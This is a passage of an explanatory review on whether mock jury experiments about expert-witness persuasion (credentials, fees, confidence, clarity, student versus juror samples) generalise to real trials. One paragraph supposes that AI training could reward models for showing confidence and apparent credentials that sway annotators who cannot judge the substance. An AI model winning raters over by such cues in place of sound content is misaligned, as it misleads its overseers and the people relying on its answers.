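# External validity of mock jury experiments on expert persuasion

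## What is a mock jury experiment, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

In a mock jury experiment, people who are not serving on a jury judge a simulated legal case as if they were. Researchers give every participant an account of the same trial, randomly vary one or more of its features, and compare the verdicts. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, dates systematic research on juries from the Chicago Jury Project of the 1950s and 1960s and the founding of the journal *Law and Human Behavior* in 1977, and notes that the vast majority of that research has used simulations. Most of what psychologists know about how expert witnesses persuade lay people comes from such experiments.

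A participant in such a study is called a mock juror. Strictly speaking, a mock jury is a group of mock jurors who deliberate to reach a joint verdict, but in many "jury" studies each participant decides alone.

Courts admit expert witnesses because jurors lack some specialised knowledge, then ask those same jurors to decide how far to believe the expert. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1901 that it is "just because they are incompetent for such a task" that jurors need an expert at all. Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma" and points out that judges face it too, because they must keep unsound testimony from the jury without knowing the field. He thinks relying on the witness's credibility instead is "more of an illusion than a solution". In recent trials over whether the weed killer Roundup had caused the plaintiffs' lymphoma,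 scientists testified on both sides, and some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer. One of the judges remarked that there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate.

Ross (2024) writes in *Mock juries, real trials* that legal and institutional hurdles make it all but impossible to study live deliberation in criminal cases. Even a researcher who could watch the jury deliberate would be unable to tell what difference an expert's doctorate had made, because the trial happens only once, and a side that can afford a distinguished expert may also have better lawyers or a better case. To isolate the effect of the doctorate, she would have to run the trial again with a less qualified witness giving the same evidence, which she can do in a simulation.

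### One experiment from recruitment to verdict

*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments involving a forensic expert in a murder trial. Study 1 is a good example of the common online design.

The participants were 464 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. To take part, workers needed an American internet address, at least 50 completed tasks and an approval rating of 95 per cent or more. They also had to confirm that they were US citizens and at least 18, which are basic requirements for jury service. Their average age was about 36. The researchers excluded another 38 people who failed questions checking whether they had read carefully.

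All participants read the same case, which the researchers had adapted from a real murder in the 1980s. In it, police find a student's car empty beside a highway and her body below a nearby overpass, and a highway patrol officer stands trial. Participants read background information and short summaries of testimony from eleven witnesses, including the officer. Then they saw a photograph and short description of an expert named Jones and read a transcript of his testimony. Jones explained touch DNA (genetic material a person leaves on a surface by handling it) and said the sample from the victim's car door belonged to the defendant. The prosecution questioned him, the defence cross-examined him, and the prosecution questioned him again.

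Each participant was randomly assigned to read about one of five versions of Jones. In four of them, he had either a PhD in molecular biology or only a bachelor's degree, and the text called him "Dr." or "Mr." to match. He was also either the technician who had collected and processed the sample or the laboratory supervisor who had only reviewed the technician's report. In the fifth version, he was an outside researcher with a PhD who had reviewed the report. The photograph and testimony stayed the same, except for the passages about who had handled the sample.

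Participants then chose "guilty" or "not guilty" of first-degree murder, based on wording the researchers took from California's statute and its instruction on reasonable doubt. They also estimated the percentage likelihood that the officer had done it, and used seven-point scales to rate how expert Jones was and how satisfying they found his explanation.

Participants rated Jones as more expert when he had the PhD. The odds of a guilty vote rose by a factor of 1.34 with each step closer to the evidence, from outside reviewer to supervisor to technician, and this effect was statistically significant. The PhD raised the odds by a factor of 1.41, but this effect was not statistically significant. The estimate for the PhD is less certain than the estimate for one step of contact with the evidence, but it is no smaller, so Gittings and colleagues go too far in concluding that credentials did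 not affect verdicts.

This experiment leaves out much of a trial. Participants did not see or hear the expert, answer lawyers' questions about whether they should serve, or discuss the case with each other. They also knew that their decisions would not send an officer to prison. Courts do not discard the votes of jurors who stopped paying attention. The experiment is also short. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors’ Perceptions*, another online experiment with a trial transcript, took participants about 30 to 45 minutes.

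Some researchers include more of the trial. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, played an audio recording of two opposing experts to 192 undergraduates, who then deliberated in juries of six for up to half an hour. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex* describes one of the more realistic experiments, held over 13 sessions in a university's mock courtroom. In each, twelve mock jurors watched a video of the trial, took notes if they wished, and withdrew to a separate room to try to reach a unanimous verdict.

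### Internal, external and ecological validity

Internal validity concerns whether what the researchers varied caused the difference they saw. Random assignment is the main way to secure it. If chance alone decided who read about Dr. Jones and who read about Mr. Jones, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

Random assignment does not protect every result in Study 1. In its largest result, each extra point of satisfaction with the explanation was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty vote. But participants rated their own satisfaction and were not randomly assigned to a level of it. A good explanation may have persuaded people that the officer was guilty, or people who already thought him guilty because of the other eleven witnesses may have been pleased to hear an expert agree. Study 1 cannot show which happened, and Gittings and colleagues left the causal question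 to a later experiment in which they varied the explanation itself.

External validity is the extent to which a causal finding holds for other people, materials and settings. Ecological validity is how closely the experimental setting resembles the real one. Writers on juries often conflate the two. For example, Bornstein uses "ecological validity" in his title, but in much of his review he examines whether results change when the participants or the form of presentation change, which is a question about external validity.

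An experiment can resemble a trial without its findings generalising, and the reverse is also possible. A typed transcript looks nothing like a courtroom, but if an expert's fee lowers jurors' trust by the same amount on paper as in person, the finding generalises. The mock courtroom sessions looked a good deal like a trial, but they all used the same trial, so they can't show whether jurors would react the same way in a different case. Realism is worth adding when its absence changes the effect under study, which researchers have to test by experiment because they can't judge it from how the setting looks.

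### Main effects and interactions

Students may be more lenient than real jurors, as critics of these experiments often say, but that alone would not tell us whether experiments on students mislead us about experts. Two imaginary comparisons, with invented conviction rates, illustrate why. In each, students and real jurors read about an expert with either a bachelor's degree or a PhD.

| Invented comparison | Participants | Convict, expert has a BA | Convict, expert has a PhD | Effect of the PhD |
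|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different severity, same response | Students | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| | Jurors | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
| Same severity, different response | Students | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| | Jurors | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

In the case where only severity differs, jurors convict 15 percentage points more often than students on average. This difference in average verdicts between two ways of running the study is a main effect of the method. Student verdicts would therefore give the wrong conviction rate for jurors but the right estimate of how much an expert's PhD changes that rate.

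Where severity is the same, both groups convict half the time on average, so a check on average verdicts would find nothing amiss. Yet the PhD sways the students and leaves the jurors cold. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the degree) depends on another (who is judging). With *C* for the conviction rate, its size is a difference between two differences:

(*C*<sub>students, PhD</sub> − *C*<sub>students, BA</sub>) − (*C*<sub>jurors, PhD</sub> − *C*<sub>jurors, BA</sub>)

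That is 20 points here and zero in the other comparison. This is the quantity that matters for research on persuasion. Bornstein likewise argues that researchers in his field have to ask whether the type of participant interacts with the variables they care about, as well as whether one group reaches harsher verdicts.

Interactions are hard to detect. With 100 people in each of the four groups and conviction rates near one half, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points on the main effect and about 20 on the interaction. The interaction's margin is larger because it subtracts one noisy difference from another, whereas the main effect averages over the two kinds of expert, which cancels some of the noise. Gittings and colleagues planned for about 100 people per group. A study of that size would miss the 20-point interaction in the table about half the time, and halving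 the margin takes four times as many participants. So when researchers report "no significant interaction" between sample and expert, the two groups may respond alike, or the study may have been too small to tell.

Whether an effect generalises can also depend on the units used to measure it. Researchers usually analyse guilty and not guilty votes with logistic regression, which measures effects as changes in odds. Doubling the odds of conviction raises a conviction rate of 10 per cent to 18 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent to 67 per cent. Two groups with different baseline conviction rates can therefore show the same effect in odds but different effects in percentage points.

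### Two routes to persuasion

The leading theory in this literature offers a reason why an expert's degree might sway a student but not a juror. It comes in two versions, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model. Both hold that people can respond to a persuasive message by working through its substance or by relying on something easily noticed about the person delivering it. With an expert witness, the substance, or central information, includes whether the expert's study had a control group, while credentials, fees and a confident manner are peripheral cues. According to Salerno and colleagues, the elaboration likelihood model holds that people do one or the other, while the heuristic-systematic model allows them to do both at once.

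Working through the substance takes effort, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) say that people do it only if they have the knowledge and time, and want to. Psychologists measure how much this motivation varies between people with a questionnaire on need for cognition, a general inclination to think hard about things. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier work in which the validity of an expert's science affected only mock jurors who scored high on the questionnaire, and other work in which the credibility of the source affected only people who scored low.

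The situation matters as well as the person. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people a message containing either two or six arguments, from a likable or an unlikable author. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the author's likability made no difference. A later experiment, reported in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, found that readers who thought the task unimportant relied entirely on the source's credibility, however strong or weak the message. When the task was important and the message clear, the content influenced readers, and it overrode the source's credibility where the two conflicted. But when the task was important and the message ambiguous, credibility still influenced them. Contested expert testimony is presumably ambiguous to most of the people who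 hear it, so even jurors who take the job seriously may be swayed by an expert's doctorate.

Most of this evidence comes from the laboratory. An exception is *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* (Verplanken, 1991), in which Verplanken tested a message about the risks of burning coal for electricity on adults of various ages and educational backgrounds in a natural setting. Credible sources were more persuasive only for people he classed as unlikely to think the message through, based on their involvement and need for cognition.

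Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes. They argue that persuasion is one process, in which a speaker's credentials are evidence for a conclusion just as an argument is. Trials give this view some support, since courts instruct jurors to consider an expert's qualifications. A juror who cannot follow the chemistry and sides with the better-qualified chemist is not obviously making a mistake, so "peripheral" should mean "about the source" rather than "irrational".

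According to the two-route models, anything in the setting that changes how able or willing people are to think should change how much weight they give to cues such as credentials. An online participant with nothing at stake has less reason to think hard than a juror does, so experiments may exaggerate the effect of credentials. But the participant also gets a short, tidy text to read at leisure, whereas a juror may sit through days of difficult testimony, so experiments may understate the effect. The theory therefore gives good grounds for expecting experiments and trials to differ, but does not by itself predict the direction of the difference.

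### Six threats, and how much realism a study needs

Critics were listing the weaknesses of jury simulations by the late 1970s; Bornstein cites a 1979 review by Weiten and Diamond, among others. *Illuminations and Shadows from Jury Simulations* (Diamond, 1997) discusses six features of typical studies that might undermine their conclusions. Study 1 of Gittings and colleagues illustrates nearly all of them.

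1. Inadequate sampling. Mechanical Turk workers meet the legal minimum for jury service, but they volunteered for a paid task, and no court summoned them.
2. Inadequate trial simulation. A few pages of summary and transcript replace the live witnesses.
3. No deliberation. Each participant decides alone.
4. Inappropriate dependent variables, that is, measuring the wrong outcome. Courts need verdicts, and researchers often prefer probabilities or rating scales because these pick up smaller shifts. Gittings and colleagues asked for both a verdict and a probability of guilt, and got largely the same results.
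5. No corroborating field data, meaning evidence from real jurors and real trials.
6. Role-playing. Participants know that their decision will have no effect on anyone.

The lack of field data differs from the other problems because redesigning the experiment cannot fix it. It also makes the other problems hard to assess. If researchers knew how real jurors had responded to comparable experts, they could see which omissions had mattered. Diamond complained in 1997 that the field still lacked the theories and data to say when more elaborate and expensive designs are worthwhile. Meanwhile, most researchers chose the cheaper option of giving students a written case instead of a trial.

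How much realism a study needs depends on its purpose. Koehler and Meixner (2014), in *Jury Simulation Goals*, distinguish three aims: developing theory, describing how juries perform, and improving the jury process. They say that researchers testing a theory should put internal validity first. If the two-route models predict that complicated language makes people rely on credentials, a study of undergraduates can show that the prediction is false. Researchers who want to describe real juries or persuade policy makers to change something also need external and ecological validity.

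Researchers sometimes draw conclusions that go beyond what their study was designed to test. Gittings and colleagues end by advising attorneys to hire experts who can communicate effectively. This advice is about real trials, but it rests on a study in which people read a transcript and voted alone. By Koehler and Meixner's standard, it needs more support than a test of theory would. Courts have made this distinction too. Bornstein notes that the US Supreme Court cited a perceived lack of external validity when it discounted research on death qualification, the practice of excluding people from capital juries because of their views on the death penalty.

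Mock jury experiments have recently gained a further use that none of the three aims covers. Companies that build AI models pay annotators to rate or compare the models' outputs, and use the ratings to train or evaluate the models. An annotator who knows no pharmacology but has to choose between two answers about it is in much the position that Hand described. If confidence and apparent credentials persuade mock jurors, they might also persuade annotators, and training would then reward models for showing them. Arguing this from mock jury experiments means generalising a second time, to people the experimenters never had in mind. This is not necessarily a larger step than generalising to real jurors, since a mock juror who reads alone at a screen for pay may have more in common with an annotator than with a real juror.

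## What do mock jury experiments say makes an expert persuasive?

Researchers who study expert persuasion usually vary something about the witness, such as the expert's degrees, fees, confidence or clarity, and keep the evidence the same. Most then measure both how participants rate the expert and how they decide the case. Experts often earn better ratings without winning more votes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reviews research on a separate question, whether jurors can tell good science from bad.

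### Credentials and complicated testimony

Credentials may matter mainly when jurors cannot follow the expert's testimony. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested this idea in *Complex Scientific Testimony* on 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, a third of whom had served on a jury. They watched a one-hour video of a civil trial in small groups, without talking to each other. The plaintiff claimed that exposure at work to PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist testified for the company. Nobody cross-examined either expert, and participants voted alone, without deliberating.

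The biochemist had either impressive or modest credentials, and he spoke either plainly or in jargon. With impressive credentials, he had degrees from prestigious universities, taught at a similar one, edited a journal and had published 45 articles on cancer. With modest credentials, he had degrees from obscure institutions, worked at a large state university and had published much less. The plain testimony mentioned liver disease where the technical version used "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed equivalent information, although in the passage the paper prints, only the plain one mentions disease in humans. The company's epidemiologist always had impressive credentials and always used jargon.

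The two-route models predict an interaction here, because jargon stops jurors from judging the biochemist's argument on its merits, however hard they try, and leaves his credentials as the best guide they have. Impressive credentials should therefore win votes when the testimony is complex and make little difference when it is plain. The percentages and group sizes in the paper imply these votes for the plaintiff:

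| Testimony | Impressive credentials | Modest credentials | Effect of credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | +29 points |
| Plain | 9 of 14 (64%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | −19 points |

The top row fits the prediction. The bottom row was a surprise, because the theory doesn't explain why a plain-spoken expert should do worse when he is distinguished. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expected a distinguished professor to sound learned and disliked it when he did not, but they note that this difference was not statistically significant.

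The interaction is 48 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 43 points because the sample was so small. About two-fifths of the interaction comes from the reversal that nobody predicted. Cooper and colleagues report *p* = .001 for the 29-point difference and *p* < .01 for the interaction, but standard tests on the votes in the table give about .18 and .04. Even those values are a little too low, because the researchers assigned whole viewing groups to each version, and there were only 19 groups. However, the interaction also appeared when participants rated their confidence in the verdict and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer.

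The explanation is less well supported than the pattern. If jargon had stopped people from understanding the biochemist, those who heard it should have done worse on a ten-question true/false test about the trial, but scores averaged 7.27 and did not differ between the four versions. Cooper and colleagues think scores were too high for differences to show. That is possible, but a test of this kind may also measure whether people remember a statement rather than whether they can evaluate it.

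The biochemist also faced an opposing expert, an epidemiologist with impressive credentials, so modest credentials made the biochemist the less qualified of the two. Experiments with a single witness don't give jurors that comparison, so they may find a smaller effect of credentials.

### Paid and frequent witnesses

Jurors may also wonder why an expert is testifying. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments in which mock jurors heard scientific testimony in a civil case. The first varied the expert's fee and credentials. The second gave every expert strong credentials and varied the fee and how often the expert had testified before. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid and testified frequently, whom they seem to have regarded as "hired guns". The third experiment added a plain version of the testimony and found that the effect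 was most likely when the testimony was complex.

This supports the earlier finding about credentials, since a different peripheral cue also had more influence when the substance of the testimony was hard to follow. The support is not fully independent, because Cooper led both projects. The jurors may have been reasonable, since someone who can't check the science has more reason to worry that a large fee has biased the expert.

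Suspicion of partisanship can affect verdicts as well as impressions of the expert. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, a national sample of 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. In some versions, one expert was "blind", meaning they had formed an opinion without knowing which side was paying. Participants found blind experts more credible. A blind expert also doubled the odds of a verdict for the side they supported and changed damages by more than $100,000. When neither expert was blind, 46 per cent of participants found negligence. Doubling the odds would raise that to about 63 per cent, a large effect by the standards of this literature.

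### Confident delivery

Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, showed 299 psychology students a video of an expert testifying at a sentencing hearing that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. Two actors each played the expert at three levels of confidence. With low confidence, his voice quivered, he stumbled over words and asked the lawyer to repeat questions. With medium confidence, he spoke steadily at a moderate pace and said he was "reasonably certain". With high confidence, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said he was "certain". The students did not deliberate.

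These differences accounted for about half of the variation in the students' credibility ratings, a very large effect that came mostly from low ratings of the nervous expert. The students rated the expert with medium confidence most credible, slightly but significantly above the one with high confidence. Cramer and colleagues conclude that credibility rises with confidence up to a point and then falls.

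The rise is convincing, but the fall has another possible explanation. The students did not rate the high-confidence expert as significantly more confident than the medium-confidence one, so they may have disliked his volume or speed instead. His wording also differed. An expert who says he is "reasonably certain" tells the jury something different about the strength of his evidence than one who says he is "certain", so the experiment does not separate manner from content.

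Its evidence on sentencing is weaker still. The students rated how likely they were to recommend death, and those who found the expert credible gave higher ratings. Credibility explained a further 47 per cent of the variation in these ratings after Cramer and colleagues allowed for support for the death penalty and a few other characteristics. But the sentencing question began with the words "Based upon the expert witness's testimony", so the students were all but told to base their answer on their opinion of the expert. The paper reports no test of whether students who saw the steady expert gave higher ratings than those who saw the nervous one, a comparison that random assignment would have protected from existing differences between the students.

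### Degrees, experience and satisfying explanations

Gittings and colleagues followed Study 1, described earlier, with two more experiments on 651 and 738 online workers, bringing their total to 1,853 participants. They used the same written murder case, and participants again did not deliberate.

As in Study 1, participants rated the expert as more expert when he or she had a PhD, but the effect was small, explaining 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in ratings in all three studies. The PhD multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.41 in Study 1 and by 0.87 in Study 2. The average of the two, weighted by precision, is 1.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.81 to 1.34. If half of jurors would otherwise convict, that interval runs from a drop of 5 percentage points in that share to a rise of 7 points. Study 3 also found no significant effect on verdicts, so the later studies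 are consistent with at most a modest effect in this case.

Study 3 also varied the explanation. One version was the original testimony. In the other, the expert reached the same conclusion on the same grounds and at nearly the same length, but rambled, sounded less sure and said "like" a lot. Participants were a little less satisfied with this version (5.67 out of 7, compared with 6.06 for the original) and thought the expert had less expertise. Verdicts did not differ significantly between the two versions.

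People who were more satisfied with the explanation still voted guilty more often, as in the earlier studies. Gittings and colleagues argue that a clearer explanation makes the expert seem more knowledgeable, which leads to guilty votes, and they found a significant indirect effect in their statistical model. But they randomly assigned only the explanation, not the impression of expertise that supposedly led to the verdict. They also asked for the verdict first, so here too the vote may have influenced the rating.

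Study 3 also offers a rough check on the 1996 finding. If people fall back on credentials when they struggle with the substance, the PhD should have mattered more when the expert rambled, but it did not matter significantly more. In a study of this size, the margin of error on that interaction is at most about 14 percentage points, so anything like the 48 points in the PCB trial would have been obvious. However, this is not a fair replication, because a rambling expert is not the same as a highly technical one, participants were fairly satisfied with both versions, and no rival expert testified.

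Cain and Smith (2025), in *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, tested a much larger difference in credentials. They recruited 425 US adults online to read a short case in which a man with schizophrenia had shot his ex-girlfriend's boyfriend and pleaded insanity. A forensic psychologist supported the plea. In one version, she or he had a PhD, board certification, more than 20 years' experience, about 4,000 assessments and 50 publications. In the other, she or he had a master's degree, two years' experience, about 100 assessments and four publications. The testimony was identical in both versions and took about 45 seconds.

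Even this contrast barely changed the expert's credibility, which averaged 152 out of 200 for the more qualified expert and 149 for the less qualified one (*d* = 0.09, about a tenth of a standard deviation). Participants rated how likely they would be to find the defendant not guilty by reason of insanity, rather than giving a verdict. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 3.92 with the more qualified expert and 4.28 with the less qualified one (*d* = 0.18). Cain and Smith call this reversal significant at *p* = .031 and suggest that the more experienced expert may have looked like a hired gun. But they used a one-tailed test, which is appropriate only for a difference in the predicted direction, and this difference went the other way. A two-tailed test gives about .06, so the reversal may not be real.

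Many participants had also not taken in the credentials. Only 35 per cent of those who read about the less qualified expert correctly said whether the expert was board-certified. Perhaps people assume that any expert a court allows to testify has the usual qualifications. If so, a weak CV may not make an expert much less persuasive unless a lawyer draws attention to it.

Showing knowledge on the witness stand may not help much either. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 students watched one of several five-minute videos in which a real expert witness displayed more or less knowledge at a sentencing hearing. The students noticed the difference, but they did not find the more knowledgeable expert more trustworthy or confident, and they liked the less knowledgeable one better. The effect on their sentencing decisions was too small to matter in practice.

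### Why ratings move more easily than verdicts

Other experiments have found the same gap between how mock jurors rate an expert's testimony and how they judge the defendant. Cain and Smith describe a study by Ferreria and Wingrove in which a forensic nurse testified about child sexual abuse. More training and more experience each made her more credible, but neither changed verdict preferences. They also describe a study by Koehler and colleagues in which a more experienced fingerprint examiner made the evidence seem stronger but didn't make the defendant seem guiltier.

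One reason is that ratings measure what the researchers changed. Someone who has just read that an expert has a PhD can easily decide to rate him as more expert. A verdict also depends on the rest of the case, which in the murder trial included eleven other witnesses, and on what jurors believed beforehand. In Cain and Smith's experiment, attitudes to the insanity defence predicted support for the plea far better than the expert's qualifications did.

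The effect on verdicts may also be real but too small to detect. In Study 3 of Gittings and colleagues, the clearer explanation raised ratings of expertise by 0.35 points, and each additional point was associated with an increase of 0.32 in the log odds of a guilty vote. If both relationships are causal, these figures imply that replacing a rambling expert with a clear one would increase the log odds by about 0.11, which would raise a conviction rate of 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. A study would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change that small. Study 3 had about 370, so its lack of a significant effect on verdicts does not refute Gittings and colleagues' account.

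Ratings are still useful for testing theories about how people form impressions of experts. They are poor evidence about what experts do to trials.

### Findings that do not survive the laboratory

Research on brain images shows why an effect should be replicated before asking whether it applies to real jurors. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2008), McCabe and Castel reported that students rated the reasoning in short articles about brain research more highly when a picture of a brain accompanied them. This suggested that a brain scan might sway a jury. But when Michael, Newman and colleagues tried to build on the effect, they could not find it. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), they combined the original data with ten new experiments on nearly 2,000 people and concluded that the image had little or no influence.

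In *Neuroimages as Evidence in a Mens Rea Defense* (2011), Schweitzer, Saks and colleagues had already tested the idea by giving written criminal cases to 1,476 people eligible for jury service. Adding brain images to an expert's neuroscientific testimony did not change verdicts or recommended sentences. Mock jurors do not reliably show this weakness, so it makes little sense to ask whether real jurors share it.

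Some findings about experts have also failed to replicate. In Study 1 of Gittings and colleagues, an expert's contact with the evidence had an effect, but this disappeared in Study 2, which used the same case and a larger sample. The technician and the supervisor then had almost the same effect on verdicts, even though participants thought the technician knew more about this particular evidence. Study 2 also newly found that people were less satisfied with a man's explanation if he had only a bachelor's degree, but did not penalise a woman for this. This difference did not reach significance in Study 3.

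The effect of a PhD on perceived expertise has replicated, at least with one team's materials. A good theory and some evidence from the hired-gun experiments support the idea that credentials matter more when testimony is complex, but the direct evidence from the PCB trial is an imprecise estimate from 54 people. A larger replication with mock jurors would be more useful now than a study with a more realistic courtroom.

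### How the experiments compare with a trial

Jurors in civil cases must often choose between experts. Cooper and colleagues cite a survey of 529 civil trials, in which 86 per cent included expert testimony, with nearly four experts per trial on average. In 57 per cent, experts from the same general field opposed each other. Among the experiments on credentials, knowledge, confidence and explanations in the table below, only the PCB trial had an opposing expert. None included deliberation, unlike the study by Salerno and colleagues described earlier.

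| | Who decides | Form of testimony | Opposing expert | Deliberation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real jury trial | Citizens summoned by a court | Live, often over days | Often | Yes | Binding verdict or sentence |
| Cooper and colleagues | 54 local adults | One-hour video of a trial | Yes | No | Civil verdict |
| Cramer and colleagues | 299 students | Video | No | No | Likelihood of recommending death |
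| *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* | 136 students | Five-minute video | No | No | Likelihood of death or life sentence |
| Gittings and colleagues | 1,853 online workers in three studies | Written transcript | No | No | Criminal verdict |
| Cain and Smith | 425 online volunteers | About 45 seconds of written testimony | No | No | Likelihood of an insanity verdict |

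## Do students and online volunteers respond to experts as jurors do?

Cramer and colleagues tested their confident and nervous experts on psychology students, and Gittings and colleagues tested their DNA expert on Mechanical Turk workers. Courts summon a wider mix of people for jury duty. Researchers know a good deal about whether students are more lenient than jurors on average, but much less about whether students react to experts in the same way, the question that matters more for these findings.

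### Students and other adults

*Law and Human Behavior* published 113 jury simulations in its first 20 years. By Bornstein's count, students played the jurors in 65 per cent of them, and the share grew over time. His 1999 review found 26 studies that gave the same case to students and to other adults drawn from voter rolls, jury pools or the local community.

Average verdicts differed between students and other adults in only five of the 26 studies. Students were more lenient in a murder trial, a robbery trial and a trial involving a battered woman's defence. In civil cases about illegal searches, they awarded more compensation than people called for jury duty, but not more punitive damages. In the fifth study, students were harsher in only one of three cases, where they accepted a claim of self-defence less often than other adults did.

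Some of these comparisons may understate the difference between students and a jury pool. In several experiments, Finkel and colleagues asked student participants to recruit the non-students, who had to be over 21. These recruits were likely to be the students' relatives and friends, who probably resemble them in education and outlook more than strangers called for jury duty would.

He also found that 24 of the 26 studies reported no interaction between the type of participant and anything else the researchers had varied. In one of the two exceptions, the researchers varied ten features of an eyewitness's evidence. Experienced jurors gave more weight than students to two of them: whether the witness had looked through mugshots and whether a weapon had been present. The other eight, including how confident the witness was, showed no significant interaction. Ten independent tests would produce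 at least two false positives about 9 per cent of the time, so this exception is not strong evidence of a difference. The other exception used a product liability case, in which minority adults found the defendant liable more often than white adults did, while minority and white students did not differ.

Two further experiments, outside the 26, bear more directly on persuasion. Halverson and colleagues played mock jurors an audiotape of a drunk-driving trial in which the judge believed the defendant either guilty or not guilty. The judge read the same instructions either way, so only the manner of reading could reveal the belief. In the first experiment, where 95 per cent of participants were students, the judge's belief made no difference. The second added adults from the community, and the judge's belief influenced verdicts with the standard instructions but not with a version the researchers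 had rewritten to be clearer. Cooper and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the PCB trial, where credentials, also a peripheral cue, mattered more when the content was hard to follow.

Bornstein gives three reasons not to worry about this result. The second experiment had only 10 to 14 people in each group, nearly half the students in the first were still in high school, and the finding is an exception among many studies that found no difference. The first two reasons are fair, but the third depends on whether those other studies were large enough to detect a difference.

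Bornstein and colleagues returned to the question in 2017 with *Mock Juror Sampling Issues in Jury Simulation Research*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies with 17,716 participants. Students and non-students did not differ in guilty verdicts, ratings of culpability or damages. Differences in sentencing and liability were small or contradictory, with yes-or-no liability verdicts differing in one direction and liability ratings in the other. The large sample makes this good evidence that students are not much more lenient than other adults on average.

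But these outcomes are all average judgments. The meta-analysis also looked at whether the gap between students and others depended on features of the study, such as how it presented the trial. It did not test whether an expert's testimony moved the two groups by different amounts.

Researchers still use reviews like these to justify treating the groups as interchangeable. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, an experiment on whether people discount a dislikeable expert, pooled 164 Mechanical Turk workers with 74 psychology undergraduates, citing earlier work that had found little difference between student and non-student decisions. The experiment used six versions of the expert, which left about 12 students per version, far too few to show whether students responded to likeability differently from the workers.

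### Clinical and statistical experts

Two articles from one research group compared students with more representative mock jurors in cases about confining sex offenders who have already served their sentences. Some US states allow this if a court finds that the offender is likely to offend again. Jurors usually decide, and they rely heavily on an expert's prediction. A clinical expert bases the prediction on professional judgment of the individual, while an actuarial expert uses a statistical tool that scores known risk factors such as earlier convictions.

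McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman (*Reality check*, 2010) presented a simulated hearing of this kind to 138 students and 240 representative mock jurors. The representative jurors were more punitive, and clinical testimony persuaded them more. Students scored higher on need for cognition, the inclination to think hard, and their verdicts correlated with their style of thinking.

These results fit the two-route models reasonably well. People less inclined to work through the evidence might well prefer an experienced clinician's opinion to a table of risk scores. The results also suggest that experiments on students could understate how far a jury defers to a clinician. But the two groups differed in age, education and much else, so the comparison cannot show that need for cognition caused the difference in their responses.

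*The Effect of Acknowledging Mock Jurors' Feelings on Affective and Cognitive Biases* (McCabe and Krauss, 2011) reports one experiment on 130 undergraduates and a second on 300 people from a jury pool. The jury-pool participants distinguished between purely clinical and actuarial testimony, but the undergraduates did not. The article was mainly about a defence tactic in which the offender's attorney acknowledged the jurors' feelings and urged them to weigh the evidence carefully. This made the undergraduates more lenient, but not the jury-pool sample.

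The difference in sample size could explain why the kind of expert testimony had a significant effect on jurors but not on students. Suppose that half of participants vote to commit the offender, that each experiment splits its participants evenly between the two kinds of testimony, and that the kind of testimony shifts verdicts by 16 percentage points in both groups. The juror experiment, with 300 people, would detect that shift about four times in five, while the student experiment, with 130, would detect it less than half the time. A significant result among jurors and a non-significant one among students is therefore quite likely even if the two groups respond identically. To show that the groups differ, researchers have to test the interaction between group and kind of testimony, preferably with both groups in one experiment.

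Sample size does not explain the result for the lawyer's tactic, because the smaller experiment found the effect and the larger one did not. So the two groups may well differ in some respects. The evidence that they respond differently to experts comes mainly from the 2010 comparison, and both articles used the same type of hearing, an emotionally charged one in which the respondent is a convicted sex offender.

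Ruva and Sykes (2022), in *With Theater, You Have to be Ready for Anything*, tested 674 students and community members using a civil case. Participants read that a registered sex offender had killed a student and that her parents were suing the university. In some versions, an expert testified about whether sex offender registration works. The expert made participants less inclined to hold the university liable, and the community members were more punitive than the students in both liability and damages. Ruva and Sykes describe these as separate effects, and their summary gives no sign that the expert swayed one group more than the other.

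### How large a difference could these studies miss?

Take the sample sizes of McCabe and colleagues and imagine the simplest useful experiment. Half of the 138 students and half of the 240 jurors hear one version of an expert, and the rest hear another. That gives groups of 69, 69, 120 and 120. If about half of each group votes guilty, the variance of each group's conviction rate is 0.25 divided by its size. The variances of all four groups add up in the interaction:

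Standard error = √(0.25/69 + 0.25/69 + 0.25/120 + 0.25/120) ≈ 0.107

The standard error is about 11 percentage points. A true difference has to be about 2.8 times that, or about 30 points, to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The table shows the chance of detecting smaller differences, and the sample needed to detect them reliably with the same ratio of students to jurors.

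| True gap between the expert's effect on students and on jurors | Chance that 378 people reveal it | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | about 3,400 |
| 20 points | 46% | about 850 |
| 30 points | 80% | about 380 |

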